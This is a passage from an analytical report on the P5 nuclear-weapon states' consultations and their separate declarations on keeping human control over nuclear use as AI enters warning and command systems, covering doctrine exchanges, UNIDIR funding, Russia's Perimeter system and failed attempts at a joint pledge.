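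The delegations present their doctrines in turn, including any changes since the last meeting, and take questions. Shah accepts that this is useful for "building baseline familiarity", but he complains that the exchanges have remained largely static because the formal presentations do little to test how the other delegations interpret, or misinterpret, what they hear.

China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is an example of what he means. In the current format, a Chinese official can present the promise and a foreign counterpart can ask about it without either changing their mind. If the American delegation privately thinks, for example, that China would break the promise rather than lose a war over Taiwan, the Chinese delegation may never hear why. Each side would then know the other's stated doctrine but still misjudge how the other would behave.

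Shah also points to the gap between doctrines and forces. A government can declare a modest purpose for its weapons while building types or numbers that seem to suit a more ambitious one. He considers this gap a primary source of uncertainty among the five and says their exchanges have not addressed it. Repeating a doctrine does not reassure governments that doubt it matches the forces they can see.

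He suggests two other formats. In a reciprocal interpretation exercise, each state would explain how it understands another state's doctrine and which capabilities led it to that view, and the other state would say what was right and wrong in that reading. In the Chinese example, the American delegation would have to state its doubts openly and name the missiles or exercises behind them. In a scenario walkthrough, the delegations would take an invented crisis and describe in general terms how their doctrines would apply as it got worse. They could also commission outside experts to run table-top exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and to report on where misunderstandings were most dangerous. His least demanding proposal is for each government to provide official translations of its doctrinal documents into all the working languages of the five.

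A government might have decent reasons to prefer the static version. An official who explains how he reads another country's forces may reveal what his intelligence services can see. Walking through a scenario may also reduce deliberate ambiguity, which several of the five value because they believe an enemy who is unsure what would trigger nuclear use will be more cautious. Shah's formats allow for this by asking only for general terms and an invented crisis. But the more general the answers, the more the exercise resembles the formal presentations it should replace. It would probably work best between delegations that already have a little trust in each other, which the five currently lack.

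The format of the exchanges also affects whether automation comes up. A delegation could describe its doctrine completely and honestly without mentioning the software in its warning system, so AI can be missing from the exchanges as the five now run them even if nobody is evasive. Discussing even a general crisis scenario would make the subject hard to avoid, because at some point a satellite would report a launch, and the other delegations could ask who checks the report and how long that person has.

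The talks on risk are similarly limited. Officials mostly describe the risks, and Shah doubts that the five will ever agree even on what those are, since they regard each other as the threat. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, has resisted additional measures. But Shah notes that both have recently been willing to discuss more specific tools, which fits the British reference to "practical steps".

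Shah thinks the five could begin with tools they already have. The United States and Russia have staffed their risk reduction centres around the clock and, by his account, have never lost contact since setting them up. He points out that many other pairs among the five have no comparable link and that no channel connects all five at once. He would like them to start by listing the existing lines, sharing what they have learned about maintaining them, and looking for backups that could survive a technical failure. They could do this without agreeing on who causes the danger.

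### The American proposal for talks among all five

The United States has called for five-way strategic stability talks aimed at a new kind of arms control that includes China. In a brief discussion of the proposal, Shah sees no clear path for carrying it out and thinks its effect is to put off formal limits between Washington and Moscow indefinitely, though he does not claim that delay was the purpose.

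New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Chatham House notes that this left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Between 2012 and 2015, American and Russian officials briefed China, France and Britain at every P5 conference on how they were carrying out the treaty and what they had learned from verifying it. These briefings were among the more concrete items on the agenda because they described rules that two of the five were following. The five now have no working arms-control treaty of this kind to report on.

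The argument for including China is that it is rapidly expanding its arsenal, and a treaty between only the United States and Russia would leave that growth unrestricted. But five-way limits are much harder to negotiate. A shared ceiling high enough to suit the United States and Russia would allow the other three to build up, while one low enough to prevent that would require the United States and Russia to give up most of their weapons. China could also reasonably ask why it should accept limits before the two largest arsenals come down. The proposal is therefore somewhat like a condition that nobody can meet, whether or not that was the intention.

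The proposal's implications for automation are even less clear. Shah describes a plan for arms control and does not suggest that AI is part of it. The five could still discuss AI in early-warning systems under "strategic stability", a broad heading that governments often use to talk about new technologies.

### What the public texts contain

The table covers the accounts of meetings in the King's College London collection. It leaves out the glossary and the joint paper of December 2021, which came out of the process but don't describe a meeting. None of the texts refers to AI, automation, new technologies or human control, so the last column lists the closest related content, on a generous reading.

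| Meeting | Recorded on doctrine and risk | Nearest to automation |
|---|---|---|
| London, September 2009 | Sharing information on doctrines; strategic stability | Responding to nuclear accidents |
| Paris, June–July 2011 | Doctrine and capabilities | Nothing |
| Washington, June 2012 | Transparency and mutual confidence | Tour of the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center |
| Geneva, April 2013 | Strategic stability | Nothing |
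| Beijing, April 2014 | Doctrines; strategic stability | Nothing |
| London, February 2015 | Doctrines; strategic stability | "All factors" affecting stability |
| Washington, September 2016 | Doctrines; strategic stability | "All factors" affecting stability |
| Beijing, January 2019 | Policies and doctrines; preventing nuclear risks | Miscalculation and misperception |
| London, February 2020 | Expert meetings on doctrine and on risk | Strategic risk reduction, undefined |
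| Online, July 2021 | Doctrine; risk as a long-term subject | Strategic risk reduction, undefined |
| Paris, December 2021 | Updates on doctrines; separate workstream on risk | Reducing the likelihood of nuclear use |
| Riyadh, February 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Geneva, July 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dubai, December 2024 | Candid discussion of doctrines | Misunderstanding and miscalculation |
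| Two meetings under the British chair, to December 2025 | Doctrines; perceptions of strategic risk | "Practical steps that could reduce risk" |

These texts are not equally good evidence of what the five discussed. Until the end of 2021, the five, or the chair on their behalf, wrote long, detailed statements. In 2015 they recorded their concern that factories making medical isotopes might interfere with the sensors that detect nuclear tests, and they announced a workshop on the quality of radiation data. Statements this detailed would probably have mentioned a session on AI if all five were willing to make it public. Before about 2018, few governments anywhere were discussing AI in nuclear forces, so its absence from the earlier statements is unsurprising. Its absence in 2019, 2020 and 2021 is more informative, because the subject was current and the texts were still detailed. This suggests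 that AI was not an agreed item of work in those years.

The notices since 2024 give little evidence of whether the five have discussed automation. Russia did not report the subjects of its meetings, so the delegates could have discussed AI without its notices showing it. The Chinese notice lists one subject. The British report is a short summary that lists three, and the "practical steps" could include almost anything. There is no official account of the New York meeting of October 2026.

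The consensus rule weakens the evidence a little further, because one delegation could have raised AI without leaving a record if another was unwilling to be seen discussing it. In January 2022, a month after the Paris conference, Fu Cong said the five should hold in-depth talks on AI among other subjects. His remark is consistent with that possibility, and also with the simpler one that they had not yet started such talks. He would have had little reason to call for them if they had already begun in Paris.

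### Shah's finding and reports of private talks

The most direct evidence from recent years comes from Shah, who wrote in April 2026 that the "absence of structured P5 engagement" on how AI is changing relations among nuclear-armed states was a growing gap. The European Leadership Network is reasonably well placed to know, since it helped to run the civil-society dialogue at the 2020 London conference and its staff have interviewed officials from the process for years. But Shah gives no source for the statement, and he was arguing for a working group on the subject, so he had some reason to present the gap as wide. He also wrote six months before the New York meeting, so his statement does not cover it.

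Others, including the Arms Control Association in its factsheet on human control, have reached similar conclusions. In June, Chatham House listed new technologies, along with doctrine and crisis communication, among the subjects on which the P5 process could make modest progress. It presented this as something for the five to take up and did not report that they had begun. All three are outside organisations that probably talk to many of the same diplomats, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

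Shah's word "structured" leaves room for a good deal of private conversation about AI. A delegate may have mentioned it while presenting on strategic risk, or two officials may have discussed it over dinner in Dubai. A press report that the five had consulted on AI could be accurate if it meant such exchanges, and it would not contradict him. To overturn his finding, a report would have to identify more definite evidence, such as an agenda item that all five accepted, a session with technical experts, or a paper that one delegation circulated and the others answered. Confirmation from a named official or a second government would strengthen the report.

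The topic of the consultation would also matter, because the five could discuss AI in cyberattacks, disinformation or conventional weapons without discussing who decides on nuclear use. Governments also use the term "new technologies" loosely. In Dall'Arche and colleagues' collection, Carmen Wunderlich writes that Germany wanted the 2026 review conference to address the challenges and opportunities of new technologies, particularly for verification, which is far removed from launch decisions. A headline about "AI talks among the nuclear powers" would therefore not be enough to show that human control had come up.

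The five probably had no agreed programme of work on AI up to the spring of 2026, though some of their officials have very likely mentioned it to each other. The first judgement rests on Shah and on the lack of any mention of AI in the detailed texts up to 2021. The second is mostly a guess, based on how often each government has raised AI elsewhere and on how hard it would be to discuss strategic risk for several years without mentioning it.

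### Do all five fund a UN centre on AI?

In October 2026, a news story suggested that the five had found common ground outside their own forum. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, an Associated Press story, covered a press conference by Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a Geneva research body that relies almost entirely on voluntary contributions. Geiss warned that the room for human judgment was narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain". The story then describes the institute's new centre on AI, peace and security and adds that, according to Geiss, "it received funding from all five major nuclear powers". The "it" could mean the centre or the institute.

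Only the reading about the institute has clear support. In UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), which covers 2025, Geiss wrote that all five permanent members of the Security Council had funded the institute for a fourth consecutive year. The report lists the amounts:

| State | Contribution to UNIDIR in 2025 (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 388,085 |
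| France | 201,266 |
| United States | 149,589 |
| Russia | 100,000 |
| China | 20,000 |

Together they gave about $859,000, or roughly 8 per cent of the institute's voluntary contributions that year. Germany alone gave more than twice as much, and China gave the same amount as the Philippines.

These figures do not show who pays for the centre. UNIDIR announced its launch on 17 June 2026 (*A new home for AI governance*, 2026), but the donor list stops at the end of March. It lists new contributions from Britain, Russia and the United States in 2026, but none yet from China or France. It also does not give the purpose of each payment. Across all donors, 44 per cent of the money in 2025 came with tight conditions on its use and another 49 per cent was meant for particular programmes, so a government's contribution may well go to the institute's work on outer space or chemical weapons. All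 five may have paid for the centre since March, but the published accounts do not establish this.

Even if they did, the centre would be a different kind of body from the P5 process. UNIDIR describes it as a permanent platform for research, dialogue and training, with a forum open to governments, companies, academics and civil society. Its remit includes command and control under military AI, and weapons of mass destruction under global security, so it could study how far machines should shape a decision on nuclear use. A government can help fund such research without accepting limits on its own forces or meeting the other four.

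The money does show that all five are willing to support the same institution while they cannot agree on a joint statement. That may help officials looking for a quieter place to begin. The institute has already studied how nuclear-armed states perceive risk, and it plans table-top exercises on how leaders decide in a crisis, which is close to what Shah wants the five to commission. If an exercise included faulty AI warnings, experts from all five countries could work through the problem without any government putting it on the P5 agenda.

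## What has each of the five said about human control?

Since June 2022, each of the five governments has written human control into at least one official document. They did so separately and in different words, which they rarely explained. The Arms Control Association, whose factsheet collects most of the passages, describes a "broad but loose consensus". The five agree on little more than that a person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and some only imply this. They differ over what people must do before and after that decision.

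### Britain promises political control

Britain made the earliest of these declarations. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022, commits the government to ensuring that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It also strongly encourages the other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments.

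Britain promised control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", which is wider than control of a launch because it also covers warheads in storage or on a submarine at sea. The word "political" limits who may exercise that control. A naval officer who could stop a faulty machine from firing would be a human in control, but the British wording seems to require a minister, in practice the prime minister.

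The promise leaves room for AI in the same systems, because it commits to human control regardless of AI's use. In UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*, the defence minister Luke Pollard later repeated the promise almost word for word, as Lord Coaker, another minister, did in the same outlet's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*. Both added that research was under way into the risks of using AI for sensitive defence work, but Coaker's ministry did not name any projects. The headline on Coaker's answer goes further than he did, because he promised only that people would keep control. The wording has survived a change of government, since Boris Johnson's Conservatives published the strategy and both ministers belong to the Labour government that took office in 2024.

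Britain did not say in this sentence how its leaders would learn of an incoming attack, or how much of that work a machine might do. It addressed those questions with two allies six weeks later.

### What the three Western states wrote in August 2022

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for the August 2022 review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in every critical action that informs or carries out "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

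The commitment to human control is seventh in a list of nine on strategic risk reduction. In the item before it, the three governments promised to keep their weapons "under persistent positive control to prevent accidents, incidents and unauthorized detonations". They evidently regarded human control as a different subject from unauthorised use, which was the closest the five leaders had come to mentioning human control in their January statement. But the three governments also introduced the whole paper as a way of carrying out that statement, and Russia and China might take this as a claim that the statement already covered human control. The claim would be weak, because the paper also includes a halt to nuclear test explosions and openness about nuclear budgets, which nobody would expect to find in the January text.

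The three governments described the commitment as "consistent with long-standing policy", which suggests that they gave up little by making it. They did not mention AI, so the commitment applies equally to an automatic system built from 1970s relays and timers, which a pledge about AI alone might not cover.

The phrase "sovereign decisions" names no office, since the president decides in France and the United States and the prime minister decides in Britain. It probably also reflects how firmly Britain and France insist that their alliances do not take the decision away from them.

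France has mostly relied on this shared text. Its national report for the 2026 review conference noted the commitment under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use", according to the Arms Control Association. The report is probably older than its usual label suggests. France's *Report Submitted by France in the Context of Actions 5, 20 and 21* (2025) is dated 7 March 2025 and covers 2022 to 2026, and France submitted it to a preparatory meeting that spring. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter post from just before the conference opened, also includes the French report among the previous year's documents. The heading covers both the weapons and the decision to use them, while the commitment beneath it concerns the steps before and after that decision.

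### Three American versions

According to the Arms Control Association, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by the U.S. Congress, urged key states in January 2021 to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". That wording concerns the decision itself. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), to maintain "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

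The review's wording follows the August paper closely but makes two changes. One is the phrase "in the loop", which, as the Pentagon defines it, requires more of a person than "involvement". But the Pentagon wrote that definition for weapons, and it doesn't fit the informing stage well, because people don't authorise data such as radar tracks. For that stage, the most natural reading of the review is that a person must approve each important judgement before it reaches the president. An administration could also read it as requiring only that someone sees the data.

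The other change is the word "terminate". None of the other four governments mentions ending a nuclear war in its declaration. Once the first weapons have exploded, communications would be failing and commanders would be under enormous pressure, so a state might be more tempted to let a machine control later salvoes than the first. The American wording requires people to inform and carry out the decision to stop as well as the decision to start.

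Congress wrote its own version into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under that section, US policy is that AI "should not compromise" the existing principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a key, so an officer who merely fails to cancel an automatic launch has not taken one. Congress thus ruled out a human on the loop at the executing stage more clearly than either administration did. The section does not cover informing the president's decisions, and "should not" is softer than a ban. But it remains law until Congress changes it, whereas each new administration can rewrite the posture review.

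The Trump administration's national report to the 2026 conference gives a third version of the US promise. It keeps the previous administration's phrase, a human "in the loop", and applies it "in all cases", both when officials inform the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and when the armed forces carry them out. The administration added "in all cases" to the 2022 wording and dropped "all actions critical to". The change could strengthen the promise, because the government can no longer exempt an action by calling it uncritical. It could also weaken it, because the older text required a person at every critical action, while a single analyst somewhere in the warning chain might satisfy the newer one. The Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the earlier policy, which is probably what the administration intended.

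This report came out in the last days of April 2026 or in May. The association dates it to May but also says it came out "ahead of" the conference, which opened on 27 April, so one of the two must be wrong. Strategic Simplicity noted shortly before the opening that Washington had not yet submitted a report. In a statement to the conference, the United States (2026) said that it had "recently released" one and had held a side event about it the day before.

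### Russia's formula and its quarrel with undefined terms

Russia has generally made its own rules for military AI. The Arms Control Association quotes a machine translation of a Russian submission to the UN, which it dates to December 2024. In the submission, Russia called human control over the operation of weapons and equipment with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the decision to use force. Russia also suggested several ways to exercise control. None of the quoted language is specific to nuclear weapons.

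In the same submission, Russia opposed using several popular terms in international agreements because, it said, international law does not clearly define them. The best known is "meaningful human control", which campaigners against autonomous weapons brought into diplomatic debates in the early 2010s. Russia also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and a phrase about how, and how much, humans are involved. The other terms it rejected name qualities that engineers want in AI, roughly that people can foresee what a system will do, depend on it, reconstruct how it reached a result and understand why.

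The objection has some merit. If a treaty required meaningful control, somebody would have to judge whether an officer with one screen and four minutes to decide had it. Russia may expect a Western government or a campaign group to make that judgment. A state that intends to comply would also want to know beforehand what it is agreeing to.

Lawyers nevertheless work with open terms regularly. The law of war requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions and to avoid "excessive" harm to civilians. Russia has accepted both duties, although no definition of "excessive" settles hard cases. States gave these words meaning through military manuals, practice and argument, and they could do the same for "meaningful". The Russian argument would also suit a government that simply wanted to avoid new limits, and the submission does not show whether that motive or concern about vague wording mattered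 more.

Russia's own wording on nuclear weapons includes the kind of terms it objects to. In its national report to the 2026 conference, quoted in English by the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, Russia stated that the president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons and that the country "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". It called this approach "an absolute constant" despite technological progress. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it and found it encouraging. Russia did not define "decisive", "involvement" or "judgment".

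Russia's positions do not strictly contradict each other, because it objected to these terms in international agreements and used them in a description of itself. If Russia writes "decisive human involvement" in a national report, it decides what counts as decisive, whereas other parties to an agreement could hold it to their own reading. This suggests that Russia's real concern is who interprets the words, which a precise legal definition would only partly address.

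Translation is a further problem. The report's promise is "strict control" by the highest military and political leadership in the newsletter's English, but "strict oversight" in the machine translation that the Arms Control Association uses. The difference probably comes from the Russian word *kontrol*, which can mean checking or monitoring as well as command. An English reader of "human control" imagines someone who can make a system act or stop, while a Russian reader may think of someone who watches over it, which is closer to a human on the loop.

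Russia also used "control" to mean which government commands its nuclear weapons. It wrote that control over them is "centralized in all cases" and "not transferred to anyone". Russia was answering critics of its deployment of nuclear weapons in Belarus, whose president, Alexander Lukashenko, has made statements that are hard to reconcile with Moscow's denial of any transfer. Because this sense of the word has nothing to do with machines, a reader who counts the mentions of "control" in a national report will overestimate how much a government has promised about automation.

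### China's two separate passages

China's fullest account is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper that its State Council Information Office published in November 2025. The Arms Control Association, in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), calls it the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years. Two passages, in different chapters, concern human control.

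The chapter on nuclear arms control describes command of China's nuclear forces as "highly centralized". Units act in the strictest compliance with the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body under Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. The government also claims to have laws and "reliable technical means" that prevent unauthorised or accidental launches. This passage does not mention AI.

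The chapter on emerging fields deals with military AI. In it, the Chinese government wrote that it is essential for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions", but did not mention nuclear weapons. The two passages amount to a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons only if they are read together, and the Chinese government did not connect them. Since the chapter is about AI, "relevant" most likely refers to weapons that use it, in which case the sentence would not cover a missile without AI. The sentence also states a principle for everyone and does not report what China itself does.

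China came closer in April 2026, in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry repeats the account of centralised command and says that nuclear forces normally keep a "moderate" alert, which the Central Military Commission raises when the country is under nuclear threat. Twenty paragraphs later, on cooperation with other countries, the ministry recalls that Xi and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China was therefore willing to repeat the words in its own name more than a year after Biden left office, but it did not expand them.

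China has made no commitment about the information that reaches its leaders. Its promise never to use nuclear weapons first might make that less worrying, because if China fires only after an attack, its leaders would be responding to explosions, which are harder to mistake than a faint trace on a radar screen. But the same two documents list strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities that China is improving. These could allow it to fire while enemy warheads were still in the air, and a false warning would then matter as much in China as anywhere else.

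### The wording side by side

The table sets out the key words of each declaration. Quotations of the Russian texts are translations.

| Declaration | What people control | Part of the chain | How firmly | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, AI strategy, June 2022 | "our nuclear weapons" | The weapons | "we will ensure"; "at all times" | None stated; allows for AI in strategic systems |
| France, Britain and the United States, working paper, August 2022 (recalled in France's national report) | "actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Informing and executing | "we will maintain" | Only "critical" actions |
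| United States, posture review, October 2022 | "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Informing and executing, including the decision to stop | "maintain a human 'in the loop'" | Only "critical" actions |
| United States, section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | "execution of decisions by the President" | Executing | AI "should not compromise" the principle | Does not cover informing |
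| United States, national report, 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing and executing, including the decision to stop | "retain – in all cases" | None stated |
| Russia, UN submission, 2024 | "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies" | Weapons in general | "an important constraint" | Not specific to nuclear weapons |
| Russia, national report, 2026 | "the field of nuclear weapons"; the president takes the decision | The weapons and the decision | "ensures"; "absolute constant" | Begins with "Overall" |
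| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Weapons in general | "essential to ensure" | "Relevant" undefined; not specific to nuclear weapons |
| China, national report, April 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | "the need to maintain" | Recalls a text agreed with one other state |

The decision is the only part of the chain on which all five agree, and their agreement is partly inferred. Russia and China refer to the decision directly. The three Western states promised that people would inform and execute decisions. They must assume that a person also decides, since it would be absurd for people to brief a machine and then carry out its orders. American and French practice, in which the president decides, supports this reading. India and Pakistan, which are outside the P5 process, hold a similar position. India's foreign secretary said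 in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

Only Britain, France and the United States have explicitly committed to human control over the steps that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia's phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" might cover early warning. China has written nothing that broad. So neither Russia nor China has clearly promised that a person will check the evidence of an attack.

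The Western states are again the most explicit about human control over executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the gap is smaller. China's insistence that units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission also suggests human control. However, that rule only requires obedience, and a fully automatic link from Beijing to a missile would carry out orders more reliably than any crew. Russia's strict control by the leadership raises the same difficulty.

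The five also disagree about who that person is. In the American and Russian texts it is the president, and in the British one a politician. The Chinese government speaks of a commission, and the August 2022 paper does not specify anyone. This hardly matters in peacetime, when everyone knows who is in charge, but it matters a great deal if the first missiles kill those people. None of the declarations contains an exception or an instruction for that case, which the Soviet Union built a system to deal with.

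### Perimeter

Soviet engineers developed Perimeter in the 1970s and early 1980s so that the country could retaliate even if an American strike had killed its leaders or cut their communications. Its main component was a command rocket, which carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and would broadcast launch orders in flight to nuclear missiles across the country. In a test in November 1984, a ballistic missile took off on an order from a command rocket. The system went on duty early in 1985.

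The Soviet Perimeter system became public knowledge in the West in October 1993, when Bruce Blair, an American scholar and former missile launch officer, wrote about it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet rocket-forces officer who had worked on the system, later described it in detail. By his account, it lay dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then checked sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, shaking ground and radiation, and checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If there had been explosions and the General Staff did not answer, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could launch the command rockets.

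Historians broadly accept this much, and Russian officials have confirmed part of it. In December 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He said it could pass on a launch order if there was no other way to reach some of the launchers.

The crew's role is harder to establish. Soviet planners considered a version with no people in it, and the nickname "dead hand" comes from that idea. Former officers and weapons designers who spoke to American researchers after the Cold War gave conflicting accounts of whether anyone had built it. Yarynich held that the leadership had not, and most later accounts follow him, but they rely heavily on a few people's memories. Public evidence about the present system is thinner still. Karakaev did not say what sensors it uses, whether the crew still makes the final decision,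 or whether engineers have added any machine learning.

Yarynich also thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation was assured even if the warning was true and he was killed. Without it, he might have felt forced to launch at once. This is a serious argument, because it suggests that automating some of what follows a decision can protect the human judgement that goes into making it. The danger is that a sensor fault and a broken link to Moscow could together put a few junior officers in charge of a nuclear war.

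Whether Perimeter fits Russia's 2026 wording depends on the version. If the crew is there and can refuse, its "involvement and judgment" are plainly decisive. The rest of the wording fits less well, because the bunker crew are not the country's "highest military and political leadership" and the president would no longer be making any decision. Russia could answer that he made it when he, or someone acting for him, switched the system on.

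A version without a crew would depend entirely on whether a single human act before the attack is enough. Russia promised human involvement "on an ongoing basis", which suggests that it is not, because a single act is not ongoing. Russia began that sentence with "Overall", which may be a small hedge or may equally just sum up the previous sentence.

Britain has a gentler arrangement for the same problem. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the letter is kept in a safe on board. A commander must read the letter and act on it, so no sensor replaces a person at either stage. But the political control that Britain promised to maintain "at all times" would then consist of a letter, possibly years old, from someone who had since died. The British government evidently regards an instruction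 given in advance as a form of control. If so, it cannot easily object when Russia describes the switch on Perimeter in the same way, though it can still ask Russia who staffs the bunker.

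## When has a joint pledge been sought, and what became of each attempt?

Since 2021, American and European officials have repeatedly asked Russia and China to match their promise of human control. No attempt is publicly known to have produced a text by all five states. The closest result is a sentence that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima in November 2024, which covers only two of the five states and only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, in Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a declaration that deals with nuclear war but omits AI.

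### The commission's advice, 2021

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, put the idea to the US government in a draft report in January 2021 and a final one in March. It recommended that the United States first declare publicly, preferably in its next nuclear posture review, that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and then press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states to declare the same. It also recommended that the United States use its strategic talks with Russia to discuss the effect of AI on crises, and start similar talks with China.

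The commissioners accepted that nobody could verify such promises, since an inspector cannot see from outside whether a command system would wait for a person. They thought the promises could still help and compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what seems safest for themselves and both end up worse off. A government that suspects its rival of automating launch procedures may automate its own to avoid being slower, which gives the rival the same reason to go further. If each had some confidence that the other was keeping people in charge, neither would need to take the risk of automating.

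An unverifiable promise does little to reassure a government that already expects to be deceived, and such governments are the most likely to automate launch decisions out of fear. The promise probably helps more between states that are merely unsure of each other. It may also help inside a government, where officials who oppose a risky design can cite their leader's pledge.

The Biden administration took the first step in its posture review of October 2022. The commission's advice had assumed regular talks, and the second step went badly without them. American and Russian officials held two rounds of strategic stability talks, in July and September 2021, and set up a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a heading broad enough to cover AI. Washington suspended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine. American and Chinese arms-control officials met in November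 2023, but Beijing halted those consultations in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Calls from the three Western states, 2022–2024

In its AI strategy of June 2022, Britain became the first of the five to call publicly on the others as a group to commit to human control of nuclear use. In August, France, Britain and the United States presented their shared commitment to that year's NPT review conference, in a paper whose title described it as a practice for nuclear-weapon states in general. Russia and China did not join the paper. Russia then blocked the conference's final document over passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops were occupying.

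In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the US State Department published a draft political declaration that any government could endorse. The draft repeated the August 2022 commitment on nuclear weapons almost word for word. The department had dropped the nuclear sentence by November, when it announced the first endorsing states. A likely reason is that most of the governments it wanted to sign have no nuclear weapons, and some would not want to appear to approve of other countries having them. More than fifty states eventually endorsed the declaration, including Britain and France, but not Russia or China.

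The sentence reappeared in September 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action", which about sixty governments endorsed at a second summit, in Seoul. They added that the commitment was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which made it easier for non-nuclear states to accept. Britain, France and the United States endorsed the document. China attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia. The Seoul text has far more supporters than any other on human control of nuclear use, but the three of the five that endorsed it had already made the promise. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States joined China in declining to sign the final document.

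### Paul Dean's appeal, May 2024

The most direct request came from Paul Dean, a senior official in the State Department's arms-control bureau. In an online briefing on 2 May 2024, he said that the United States, France and Britain had each made a clear and strong commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, and that a similar statement from China and Russia would be very welcome to the United States and among the P5. He was therefore asking for two declarations that, together with the Western ones, might become a norm for all five.

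Dean made the request publicly, to journalists, which took little effort and put pressure on both governments. It also gave them an easy reason to refuse, because agreeing would have looked like accepting an American standard. Russia, one of the two, chaired the P5 process at the time and would have had to put the matter on the agenda. American diplomats may also have raised it privately, but nobody has published an account of that.

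That spring and summer, neither Russia nor China made the statement Dean wanted. China was promoting a different pledge, a treaty in which the nuclear-weapon states would agree not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department, had urged them to negotiate one in February 2024, before Dean's appeal, and China submitted a paper on the idea to an NPT preparatory meeting in July. Beijing and Washington were each seeking a promise that the other did not want to make.

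China and Russia later met Dean's two requests in part, each acting separately. China accepted a narrow version in Lima six months after his appeal. Russia wrote its formula about "decisive human involvement" into its national report in 2026, two years after the appeal and after the Biden administration had left office. Neither government presented its words as a response to Dean, so his appeal may have had no effect on either.

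### Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024

The United States and China took at least a year to agree on the Lima sentence. In November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited unnamed sources saying that the two leaders were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge, but agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met for the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024, twelve days after Dean's briefing, and did not produce a joint text.

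Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. They affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. It was the first time China had accepted the need for human control in a text agreed with another nuclear power.

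Each government included the sentence in its own summary of the meeting, in matching terms, but the leaders did not sign a joint statement. The summaries are weaker than a signed document, though neither government can later say the other invented the agreement.

The United States and China announced no talks on what the Lima sentence required and no other follow-up, and Biden left office nine weeks after Lima. The five met in Dubai less than three weeks after Lima, with China in the chair. Britain, France and Russia could probably have accepted the sentence, since Britain and France had promised more and Russia's president reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself. The Americans or the Chinese may have suggested extending the sentence to all five, but neither has said so.

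### The NPT conference, April–May 2026

The review conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026 gave the five their best formal opportunity so far for a joint pledge. By the time it closed, each had written about human control in a document of its own, so a short joint sentence on the decision to use nuclear weapons would have required no new promise from any of them. General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, also added some outside pressure.

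The five did not publish a joint statement, on human control or on anything else. Nobody has reported whether they tried to draft one.

A second route was to include a line on human control in the conference's final document. The parties adopt that document by consensus, so all five would have had to agree to the line. It would have been weaker than a pledge by the five themselves, because it would have expressed the view of the whole conference, and each nuclear power could have read it as applying mainly to the others. But it would have been the first text on the subject that all five had accepted.

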